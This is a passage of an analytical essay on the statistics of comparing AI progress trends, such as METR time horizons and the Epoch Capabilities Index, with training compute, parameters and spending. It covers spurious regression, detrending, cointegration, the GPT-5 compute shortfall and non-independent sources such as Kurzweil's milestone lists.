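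METR argued for a steady exponential by comparing it, on data up to March 2025, with linear growth and with a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than either. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because horizon growth showed no sign of slowing. These comparisons ruled out large departures from exponential growth but not a gentle bend.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tested gentler alternatives. The reanalysis used item response theory, but let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and made ability a function of release date. Moss then fitted four shapes to the results from METR's newer suite. "Linear" means steady exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic shape accelerates, the power law can either accelerate or slow down, and the saturating shape approaches a ceiling. All four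 predicted left-out data about equally well. Their forecasts for when models will complete very long tasks half the time are far apart:

| Shape | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
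| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

If the linear shape is right, the doubling time is 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. That is 0.84 OOM per year (0.71–0.98), the same slope as METR's fit since 2023. The match confirms that METR's arithmetic doesn't depend on its statistical model, but it doesn't confirm that the slope is constant. Moss considers the interval too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

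A METR researcher replied that results going back to GPT-2 would probably count against some of the shapes. Moss then added the older data, and the shapes still fitted about equally well, but the longer series had a visible kink that a single smooth curve fitted poorly. For comparing slopes, the kink matters more than the similar fits, because a slope fitted to the data since 2019 averages two different rates.

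Moss and METR's researchers also disagreed about 80% horizons. Moss's estimates were roughly a tenth of METR's, while a statistician who works with METR had got values about twice METR's. Moss describes this as mostly a shift in level, which would move forecasts by about a year and leave the slope largely unchanged.

Training compute for the largest models has a kink too. When Epoch AI compared a single exponential with a bent one for the ten largest models since 2010, the bent line did better in all 1,000 random resamples. In most of them, the slowdown fell between late 2016 and August 2019. For notable models as a whole, no bent or curved trend was clearly better than a straight one. Before comparing slopes, an analyst should run this check on both series, and compare them piece by piece if either one bends.

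A slope can also be wrong because of how METR turns test results into horizons. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR describes a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made every success curve too shallow. This lowered the horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, by up to 20% for recent models, which made the trend too steep. If the error grew steadily from zero for GPT-4 to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, it added about 0.04 OOM per year to the slope. The corrected slope since 2023 would be about 0.80, and its difference from the compute slope would shrink from 0.14 to 0.11.

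The note also tests changes that depend on judgement, and most of them lower the latest horizons. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 12 hours to about seven, while the estimates for most other models change by 5 to 10%. METR attributes nearly all of the drop to a handful of machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

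Noise in the human times works in the same direction. Many of the tasks with the longest estimated times are in that group partly because their estimates are too high, so a model that passes them gets too long a horizon. To gauge the effect, METR's researcher added noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to no noise. This reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7.6 hours, but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. The researcher stresses that the method is very uncertain and that the true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. Capping every task at eight hours instead lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

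A correction of 36% is about 0.2 OOM. Applied to the last of twelve models spaced evenly over three years, it lowers the slope by 0.03, or by 0.05 with nine models over two years. These shifts are smaller than the statistical error, and METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. But several corrections that all lower the newest points would add up, rather than average out as random errors tend to. They would bring the horizon slope since 2023 closer to the compute slope and move the horizon slope since 2019 further from it.

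### Finding a match among many measures

The tests above assume that the analyst chose the two measures before seeing their slopes. But people often look through many growth rates and then pick out a pair that agrees. The chance of finding such a pair rises quickly with the number of measures.

Suppose that growth rates are independent and scattered uniformly over a range of 0.95 OOM per year. This is about the distance between the slowest and fastest of the rates tabulated earlier, 0.30 for parameters and 1.24 for the horizon since 2024. Count two rates as matching if they are within 0.05 of each other. The probability that at least one pair among n measures matches is

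P = 1 − (1 − (n − 1) · 0.05/0.95)ⁿ

| Measures | Pairs | Chance of at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 28% |
| 5 | 10 | 69% |
| 8 | 28 | 97% |

A match between two measures named in advance would be mildly surprising, but among eight measures we should expect to find at least one. In the earlier table, for example, the cost of training grows by 0.54 OOM per year, and the time horizon has grown by 0.56 OOM per year since 2019. Nobody had predicted this match, and it doesn't need an explanation. Real growth rates are neither independent nor uniformly distributed, so the percentages are only a guide. Rates that cluster produce even more matches, and so does trying several starting dates for each measure.

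In 2026, for example, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the horizon was now growing about tenfold a year. A footnote called it "a bit suspicious" that effective compute and the revenue of AI companies were growing at the same pace. The author said the horizon might have become more closely tied to effective compute, but leaned towards coincidence because the horizon had historically grown more slowly.

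Three matching rates look more impressive than two, but how much they show depends on how closely they match. Three independent random rates would all agree within 0.05 OOM less than 1% of the time, but within 0.30 OOM about 24% of the time. The post's "about tenfold" is closer to the looser standard. Its figure for the horizon is a compromise between a doubling every four months since 2024 and every three months in 2025 alone, which correspond to 8-fold and 16-fold growth a year, a range of 0.30 OOM. METR's fit since 2024 gives 17-fold. For effective compute, the estimates of Fogelson and colleagues imply 11-fold growth at the frontier, and the post offers no figures for revenue. With eight measures to choose from, it is almost certain that some three would agree within 0.30 OOM.

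The horizon's growth has also matched different measures at different times. While the horizon was doubling every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year, it matched physical compute, which Whitfill and colleagues put at three to four times a year. After it sped up, it matched effective compute and revenue instead. This could not have happened if the horizon had a fixed relation to any one of these measures. The post forecasts that the horizon will return to seven-month doublings by 2027. If effective compute is still growing tenfold a year then, the two will no longer match.

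## Why rising series correlate without a connection

An analyst who names two measures in advance avoids picking a match out of many, but correlating them model by model will still nearly always give a strong result. Two quantities that both rise steadily for several years correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Statisticians use the term "spurious regression" for a regression that shows a strong relation between unrelated series because both trend or drift.

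### How much correlation the calendar supplies

Suppose that log horizon rises by 0.5 OOM per year and log compute by 0.7. Each scatters around its line with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM, and the two scatters are unrelated. Release dates spread evenly over T years have a variance of T²/12, so the correlation between the two logs is about

r = s₁ · s₂ · T²/12 / √((s₁² · T²/12 + σ₁²) · (s₂² · T²/12 + σ₂²))

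where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes and σ₁ and σ₂ the scatters. With six years of data, T²/12 is 3, and

r = 0.5 · 0.7 · 3 / √(0.79 · 1.51) = 1.05 / 1.09 = 0.96

With twelve models, the standard test would put the odds of such a correlation arising by chance at less than one in a million, even though the example contains no link.

The formula is the product of two simpler correlations, the one between log horizon and the date (0.97) and the one between log compute and the date (0.99). A high r therefore shows only that both lines are fairly straight. It also rises with the length of the record:

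| Years of data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.99 |

The correlation also depends little on whether the slopes match. If the horizon grew twice as fast, at 1.0 OOM per year, r would rise only from 0.96 to 0.98.

An econometrics text from Reed College regresses attendance at American baseball games on income per person in Botswana. The relation is so strong that the test gives a probability of 3 × 10⁻²⁹ for a chance result. If the income figures were American, the relation would seem plausible, because richer people might go to more games.

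### Marriages, deaths and random walks

Statisticians have known about the problem for a century. Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. By the usual formula, the odds against this happening by chance were many millions to one. Yule thought it absurd to attribute both declines to the progress of science. He was also dissatisfied with the common answer that time was the shared cause, because he could not regard time itself as a cause. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear over a much longer record, and that the odds given by the formula were badly wrong.

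The formula assumes that each observation is independent of the one before. Yule showed what happens when this assumption fails, using two waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero, but over almost any small part of the cycle it is close to +1 or −1, because each wave is nearly a straight line there.

He then experimented with playing cards, counting black cards as positive numbers and red ones as negative. Of 600 correlations between samples of ten random numbers, 6% were stronger than 0.6 in either direction. Next he made series from running totals of random numbers. This time 32% of 600 correlations were stronger than 0.6, although the totals had no tendency to rise or fall. METR re-estimated 14 models on its newer task suite, only slightly more than the ten values in each of his series.

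A running total of random numbers is called a random walk. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated independent random walks 50 steps long and regressed one on another. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find a relation in about 5 of 100 runs, but it did so in 76. When they used five unrelated walks as explanatory variables instead of one, it did so in 96. A regression of the time horizon on compute, parameters, training data, spending and chip sales would also have five explanatory variables.

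Measurement noise does not prevent this. When Granger and Newbold added noise to their random walks, the test still failed in 64 of 100 runs with one explanatory variable. Longer series don't prevent it either. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, recounts how Yule's simulated correlations seemed never to settle on a value, and credits Phillips (1986) with deriving the distribution they follow instead.

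### Steady trends and random walks with drift

Granger and Newbold's walks had no built-in direction, whereas compute and time horizon clearly rise. A rising series can come about in two ways. If it has a deterministic trend, it scatters around a fixed line:

yₜ = a + s · t + eₜ

If it is a random walk with drift, each value starts from the previous one:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + s + eₜ

A series with a deterministic trend and a random walk both rise by s a year on average, but a surprise, eₜ, affects only its own year in the first and permanently shifts the level in the second. If a typical yearly surprise is 0.2 OOM, then after six years the series with a deterministic trend is still about 0.2 OOM from its line, while the random walk is typically 0.2 · √6, or 0.49 OOM, away.

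Regressing log horizon on log compute gives nearly the same coefficient in both cases, about 0.70 in the example above. Like the elasticities calculated earlier, this coefficient is close to the ratio of the slopes and doesn't measure the effect of compute.

Subtracting a straight line from each series removes the false correlation if both trends are deterministic, because only unrelated scatter remains. If both series are random walks, the subtraction leaves two wandering paths, which can still correlate by chance, as Yule's running totals did.

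AI data probably contain both lasting and temporary surprises, since better training methods carry over to later models while an error in measuring one model's horizon affects only that model. A dozen models are too few to tell which kind dominates.

### Taking out the trend

The simplest remedy is to add the release date, t, to the regression:

log H = a + γ · log C + δ · t + e

The date term accounts for anything that rises steadily over time. The coefficient γ then measures whether models with unusually high compute for their date also have unusually long horizons for their date.

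The deviation test does the same thing but is easier to check by eye. The analyst fits a line to log compute against the date and another to log horizon against the date, keeps each model's distance from both lines, and regresses one set of distances on the other. This gives exactly the same γ. The idea goes back at least to Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, which treats the rapid movements of two series as a separate problem from the slow ones.

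Both versions can estimate an effect only from compute's departures from its trend, which are usually small. In the example, the date accounts for 97% of the variation in log compute. Only the remaining 3% can be used to estimate the effect, which by itself makes the standard error of γ about six times as large. With twelve models, the 95% interval would extend about 0.7 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.3 would then be compatible both with no effect and with the elasticity of 0.62 that Ho and colleagues' figures imply within model families.

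The chance of detecting a real link is correspondingly low. With twelve models, the deviations must have a correlation of at least 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.5, a test would detect it only about a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 30 models.

Errors in the compute estimates make a real correlation even harder to detect. Epoch AI puts the compute for GPT-4o between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 10% chance that the true figure is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.27 OOM. If real departures from the compute trend are typically 0.2 OOM, errors of 0.27 OOM shrink a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.3. The test with twelve models then detects it about one time in seven.

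Some compute estimates are derived from capability, so using them to test whether compute and capability are related is circular. For example, Epoch AI imputed the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its benchmark scores, so an analyst should leave that model out.

For random walks, the safer remedy is to compare changes. The analyst subtracts each model's value from the next one's, which removes the accumulated wandering, and regresses the changes in log horizon on the changes in log compute, with a constant to absorb the drift. When Granger and Newbold did this with their random walks, the rate of false findings with one explanatory variable fell from 76% to 8%. They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and autonomous expenditure from 1947 to 1962, in which the adjusted R² was 0.99 with levels but −0.03 with yearly changes.

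But changes between successive AI models are hard to measure. By Epoch AI's central estimates, compute rose 4.4-fold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released three months later, while the horizon rose from 60 to 101 minutes. However, the estimates range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the earlier model and from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ for the later one, so compute could have halved or grown 18-fold. The uneven gaps between releases add another difficulty.

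Comparing changes also throws away information about levels. Cointegration tests keep it. Two random walks are cointegrated if some combination of them does not wander:

log H − γ · log C = a + uₜ

where uₜ keeps returning to zero. Household spending and income are the usual example. Both may drift upward unpredictably, but spending can't stay far above or below what income supports. For any two series with steady drift, some value of γ cancels the drift. Only a real connection would also cancel the wandering.

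Engle and Granger (1987), in *Co-integration and Error Correction*, developed the standard procedure. The analyst first checks that each series is a random walk, then regresses log horizon on log compute and tests whether the leftover gaps shrink over time. This test needs stricter thresholds than usual, because the regression has already chosen γ to make the gaps small. If the series pass, a further regression, called an error correction model, estimates how the horizon responds both to the latest change in compute and to the gap left over from before:

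Δlog H = c + β · Δlog C − α · (previous gap) + e

Here β is the immediate effect and α is the share of the gap that closes by the next observation.

The procedure assumes regular observations and a stable γ, and it needs many more models than METR has measured. Even if the gap halved from each model to the next, which would be a fast correction, the test statistic with twelve models would be around −2, while the threshold in long series is about −3.3. With 33 models, the chance of passing would still be only about 50%. Failing a cointegration test with so few models is therefore almost no evidence that the two series are unconnected.

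Granger and Newbold recommended running the analysis on both levels and changes and interpreting the results together. They noted that in a smooth series of about twenty terms, another term adds very little information because it mostly repeats the one before. An analyst with a dozen models can also run both analyses, but should report the interval for γ with any conclusion about whether a relation exists.

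### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

When a statistical test has so little power, one large departure from trend can be more useful than many small ones. OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 provided one. Every earlier GPT model had used more training compute than its predecessor, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February.

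GPT-4.5 used roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training compute, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, accounted for almost all of GPT-4.5's training compute. If compute had grown fivefold a year from GPT-4, GPT-5 would have used about 9.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a similar figure, 10²⁷, based on the usual hundredfold increase between GPT generations. GPT-5 was therefore at least 0.68 orders of magnitude below the compute trend.

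GPT-5's capability was not below trend. With an elasticity of 0.62 and no other change, a compute shortfall of 0.68 OOM would put its time horizon 0.42 OOM below the trend line, at about 65 minutes. METR measured 214 minutes, 0.10 OOM above the line fitted earlier to seven models. The Epoch Capabilities Index also puts GPT-5 close to trend. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at 147.1, and growth of 14 points a year would bring that to about 151.4 by August. GPT-5 scores 150, and the 1.4-point gap is smaller than the interval for o3 alone, which is about three points wide. Epoch AI also considers GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at coding and search, despite its smaller training run.

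Other models show the same pattern. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 0.19 OOM per year. Compute grew by 0.70 OOM per year among the models that used the most, but these were often not the most capable. METR's horizons grew by 0.84 OOM per year from 2023. The slopes of 0.70 and 0.84, which seemed close in the earlier test, therefore describe largely different models. The horizon grew more than four times as fast as training compute did for most state-of-the-art models.

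The timing doesn't match either, because capability accelerated while the training compute of leading models lagged behind its old trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the leading ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster that October.

Together these findings are strong evidence against the simplest link, that the size of the final training run sets the horizon, but they don't show that pre-training compute has stopped mattering. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, released within eight months of each other, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute when methods barely change. By that estimate, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 at least as much as its extra compute would predict. *How to update if pre-training is dead* also calls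 GPT-4.5 very impressive next to the original GPT-4 and attributes its poor reputation to comparisons with newer models.

GPT-4.5 looked weak beside reasoning models, which improved through new post-training methods. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, which refines the model afterwards. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods can match the old performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training gives the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million. This cuts the total cost by 89%, or almost one order of magnitude.

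The total also hides growth in the smaller part. Raising post-training from $2 million to $20 million on top of $200 million of pre-training increases the total by only 9%, or 0.04 OOM. Developers could therefore scale up the most productive part of training very quickly, and a deviation test using total training compute would miss it.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and thinks that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. If developers find better methods through experiments, R&D compute is a more sensible input than training compute, and GPT-5 no longer contradicts a link between compute and task length.

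This is the more plausible reading, but the evidence for it is weak. The 2025 figure is a projection. The 2024 figure assumes that OpenAI spreads the cost of its research chips over two years. Spreading the cost over four years would raise the figure to about $7 billion and reduce growth to 1.3-fold. R&D spending also covers everything a company develops, so GPT-5's share is unknown. Even a single model's compute is hard to define, because when a larger model generates training data for a smaller one, it's unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the larger model's compute.

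Replacing an input that failed also brings back the problem of picking one match out of many, so the new input has to be tested with predictions about models that weren't used to choose it. Epoch AI made one such prediction in September 2025. It reasoned that post-training was growing too fast to remain a small share of total training compute for much more than a year, after which training compute would return to its trend, and that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

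### Links that leave no trace in the deviations

The deviation test can also miss a real connection. In the extreme case, compute grows at exactly the same rate every year and causes all the growth in time horizon. Compute then never departs from its trend, so the test has no deviations to compare.

A delay has a similar effect. Suppose the horizon depends on average log compute over the past three years, with an elasticity of 0.8, because experiments take time to turn into better methods. If compute is 0.3 OOM above trend for one year, that average rises by 0.1 OOM and the horizon by 0.08 OOM. This rise would be too small to notice in the seven-model example, where horizons scatter around their line by 0.18 OOM. Yet compute growth of 0.70 OOM per year would account for all of the horizon's growth of 0.56 OOM per year.

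Correlated deviations would not prove that compute drives the horizon either. Extra investment might pay for bigger training runs and better training data in the same year, which could lift both series above trend.

A lasting change in compute growth would be much more informative than yearly fluctuations. If compute growth in the same example halved to 0.35 OOM per year and stayed there, the three-year average would be 0.875 OOM below its old path after four years. The horizon would be 0.70 OOM below its old path, or about a fifth as long as the old trend implied. That gap would be clear even with METR's present uncertainty.

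## Whether the agreeing measures are independent

Since two rising series correlate so easily, people often point to several that agree. The extra series add evidence only if their errors are separate. Suppose there are n estimates of one growth rate, all equally precise, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as precise as that of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

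independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, three estimates are worth 1.5 independent ones and fifteen are worth 1.9. However many more an analyst adds, the total never reaches 2.

Two AI measures can share errors when researchers calculate one from the other or base both on similar tests. Even without shared errors, they can rise together because the same money pays for everything they measure, which makes their agreement less surprising.

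### Compute contains parameters and data

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In training, each parameter needs about six operations per token: two to multiply and add, and roughly four more to work out how the parameter should change. Training compute C is therefore

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the constant 6 drops out of the slopes:

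s_C = s_N + s_D

For dense models, anyone who knows how fast parameters and data grew can calculate how fast compute grew, so a chart of all three has only two independent lines. Even if parameters and data varied independently and by equal amounts, log compute and log parameters would have a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, because log compute is a sum that includes log parameters. An analyst who calculates compute from a parameter count that is twice too high will also get a compute estimate that is twice too high. Estimates based on chips and running time avoid this problem.

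The identity leaves open how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained several hundred models to find the best division for a given budget. Their recipe, known as Chinchilla after the model they built with it, increases both in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives

C ≈ 120 · N²

so parameters grow as the square root of compute. If compute grows at 0.70 OOM per year, parameters and data each grow at 0.35. For GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the recipe gives a dense model of about 410 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens. With ten times the compute, it gives 1.3 trillion parameters.

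Our World in Data's rates since 2010, 0.30 for parameters and 0.60 for compute, are in exactly the ratio the recipe predicts. That match is partly luck, because developers built most of those models before the recipe existed, and GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter. The slopes for parameters and data also add up to between 0.66 and 0.70, a little more than the 0.60 for compute, probably because the three figures don't cover quite the same models.

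### Why reported parameters stopped growing

The relation between parameters and compute no longer holds in the published data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey that takes its model data from Epoch AI, finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years while training compute kept rising. At 0.70 OOM per year, compute grows 125-fold in three years. Under the Chinchilla recipe, parameters would have grown 11-fold over the same period, to about 11 trillion.

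More data can explain part of the gap. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more data than the recipe recommends. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens, or 250 per parameter. With the same compute, a model trained by the recipe would have been about 3.5 times as large. If parameter counts had stayed flat and all the growth in compute had gone into data, a developer who used 10 trillion tokens three years ago would now need 1,250 trillion, but Stanford HAI puts the training data of leading models in the tens of trillions.

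Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, make the gap harder to explain. For these models, N in the compute formula is the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active count and would give 18 times as much with the total. This design lets developers add parameters without adding compute, so total parameters should have grown faster relative to compute, not slower. If the total stayed flat while models used a smaller share of their parameters per token, the active count fell.

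Reinforcement learning adds compute without adding parameters. The model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The formula omits this compute if D counts only pre-training tokens. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, used to take about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. Raising it to the same amount as pre-training would double the total, adding 0.30 OOM of the 2.1 OOM needed for three years of growth.

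The remaining explanation, non-disclosure, probably accounts for most of the break. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders can still estimate the compute, so these models stay in the compute series but drop out of the parameter series. Stanford HAI itself thinks the flat line probably understates the true growth. It also says a 32-billion-parameter model has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4. That would give Grok 4 close to 2.9 trillion, so even "near 1 trillion" is a loose description.

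Since 2023, the parameter series has a slope of about zero, while time horizon has a slope of 0.84. This difference is no better evidence against a connection than the earlier similarity was for one, because the parameter series is missing the models that matter most.

### Money and chips as common causes

Investors' money pays for larger training runs, more data, more experiments and the staff who improve training methods, so all of these can grow when investment grows. Hardware also links the curves. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A long stoppage in TSMC's factories would slow training runs and experiments at the same time.

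A common cause justifies some predictions. If investors cut their spending, an analyst can expect compute to grow more slowly, and probably the time horizon too. Compute can also help predict the time horizon even if it has no effect on it, as long as spending keeps affecting both in the same way.

A correlation between compute and task horizon doesn't show what would happen if someone changed compute alone. The two could have always risen together even if extra money lengthened horizons only by paying for better training data. In that case, a legal cap on the size of training runs would leave the horizon unchanged as long as developers kept spending the same amount on data.

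A common cause also does not guarantee equal slopes. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow by 0.54 OOM per year. If compute has an elasticity of 1.3 with respect to spending and task length has one of 0.8, their slopes are 0.70 and 0.43 OOM per year. Spending would drive both increases, but it would not by itself explain a match between their slopes.

An analyst with good data on spending can remove its influence with a partial correlation. Let x and y be compute and horizon, measured as distances from trend, and let z be spending, measured the same way:

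r(xy given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) · (1 − r_yz²))

If compute and horizon have a correlation of 0.64, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with spending, the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.64 − 0.8 · 0.8 = 0, so spending accounts for the whole relation. If errors in the spending figures reduce the two correlations with spending to 0.6, the partial correlation becomes 0.28 / 0.64, or about 0.44, and the analyst sees a link that doesn't exist. Since outsiders have to piece together AI companies' spending from filings and estimates, adjusting for it will usually remove too little of its effect.

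### The dispute over the 2024 acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon come from separate organisations and use separate formulas, so their agreement looks like better evidence than a match between parameters and compute. Epoch AI found that the leading ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and it treats the 40% speed-up in the time horizon later that year as support. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis replies that a change in the tests could have produced both accelerations.

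The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, and so did many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes in ECI about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so they separate stronger models from weaker ones more sharply. The ratio is about 2 without regularisation, a penalty in Epoch AI's method that pulls the slopes towards zero. He suspects that the new benchmarks tilted the index towards what reasoning models do best, which would make rapid progress at reasoning look like rapid progress in general.

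ECI is designed to allow for differences in slope, so steeper benchmarks don't automatically distort it. In the worst case, it would count all the extra steepness as model improvement, and steady progress would appear to speed up by 50% with the published slopes or 100% with the unpenalised ones. The steeper slopes could account for the whole 90% speed-up only if ECI left nearly all of the larger difference uncorrected. A tilt towards reasoning could add to the distortion, but nobody has measured by how much.

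Lewis attributes METR's acceleration to the transition between two sets of tasks. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are "software atomic actions", single steps that take a person seconds. Most of the rest come from HCAST, a collection whose tasks usually require many steps. Lewis observed that scores began rising faster once models passed about 25%, where the short tasks end and the long ones begin.

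Multi-step tasks can make steady progress look like acceleration. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its score rises by 5 points on one-step tasks but by 25 points, from 35% to 60%, on tasks with ten independent steps. Two of METR's results fit this account. Models succeed less often on short tasks than the fitted success curves predict, and METR's original paper found a steeper trend when it used only HCAST tasks.

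However, METR gives old and new models the same tasks, so its suite did not change in 2024 as ECI's mix of benchmarks did. The part of the suite that separated the leading models did change. For Lewis to be right about both measures, those models must have reached METR's join at about the time benchmark designers turned to reasoning. This is plausible, since designers aim their tests at what current models find hard, but it is an extra assumption. METR's early comparison without the shortest tasks also found nearly the same growth since 2023 as since 2019, which suggests that the join has only a small effect. However, that comparison ended in early 2025 and included few reasoning models.

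Epoch AI also looked for the acceleration in two narrower sets of results, and found it in a group of mathematics benchmarks but not in WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, so it lacks the suspected cause of the acceleration, a join between old and new tests. Lewis therefore treats it as a rough negative control, where no acceleration should appear. In the mathematics group, only one benchmark predates 2024, and its slope is 30 to 40% lower than the others'. The bend in that group looks smaller than the one in ECI, as Lewis would expect if the slopes changed less, though he admits he may be seeing what he wants to see.

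WeirdML could show an acceleration despite its shallow slope of 0.08. Near a score of 50%, growth of 14 ECI points a year would raise a model's WeirdML score by about 28 percentage points a year, compared with 15 at the earlier pace of about 7.4 ECI points a year. A difference that large should be visible if enough models took the test. The result is therefore evidence against a general acceleration, but it comes from one benchmark, which may depend on skills that the new training methods improved less.

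Lewis calls his own case "far from conclusive". The slopes may have become steeper while ECI correctly allowed for the change. Old benchmarks may have shallow slopes only because most recent models score close to 100% on them, which leaves few useful results to fit. He looked up some of the release dates himself and did not recalculate the index with different subsets of benchmarks.

His argument still weakens the support that each measure gives the other. If both respond mainly to reasoning, their agreement shows that models began improving faster at reasoning, which few people dispute, but it adds little support to the claim that AI ability in general sped up. Researchers could test that claim by giving models from before and after April 2024 the same set of tests, including older ones that don't centre on reasoning and that the best models have not yet mastered. Lewis's explanation fails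 if progress on those older tests also sped up in 2024.

### Kurzweil's fifteen lists

People appealed to agreeing sources in a similar way long before these benchmarks existed. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that technological change is accelerating towards a "Singularity", a period in which it becomes fast enough to transform human life irreversibly. In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil (2005) plots milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web in a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, as the gaps shrink from two billion years between life and the first complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web.

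Kurzweil chose those events himself, so he anticipated the objection that he had picked ones that fit the trend. He answered with a second chart, which shows the same trend and combines fifteen lists, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. He acknowledges that the lists give different dates for some of the same events, but he regards this as noise that only thickens the line.

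Most of the lists came from the physicist Theodore Modis. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis explains that he first used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. After critics said his choice might be biased, he looked for other people's lists and ended up with thirteen, containing 302 dates. He supplied the precise dates for the lists from Sagan and the museum, and for one that the biochemist Paul Boyer had sent him without any. The thirteenth list was his own, and he acknowledged that the other twelve had influenced it.

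When Kurzweil's book appeared, Modis objected to this use of his data. In *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), he says that neither his own list nor Boyer's, to which he had added the dates, was independent of the rest. Only Sagan's dated list covered the whole period from the Big Bang to the present. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Kurzweil had also included a list from Modis's second article, but it was an average of thirteen lists already on the chart, so it added no new information.

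The outside lists also overlap. The Britannica list has fifteen events, not counting its final entry, "Present", and at least eight of them are also in the museum's list: the oldest life, multicellular organisms, land plants, insects, dinosaurs, birds, the extinction of the dinosaurs and modern humans. Two writers may well choose the same event because it was important, but if they learned their history from similar textbooks, they probably also share a habit of describing recent times in more detail. Averaging the lists reduces errors that differ between them but doesn't remove a shared habit. If the errors of any two lists have a correlation of 0.5, averaging all fifteen lists reduces error less than averaging two independent ones would.

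Kurzweil describes the charts as showing exponential growth in order and complexity. Modis calculated his complexity curve from the intervals between milestones, so it is not an independent measure. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all milestones are equally important, which makes the complexity each one adds inversely proportional to the interval that follows it.

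### Why such charts come out straight

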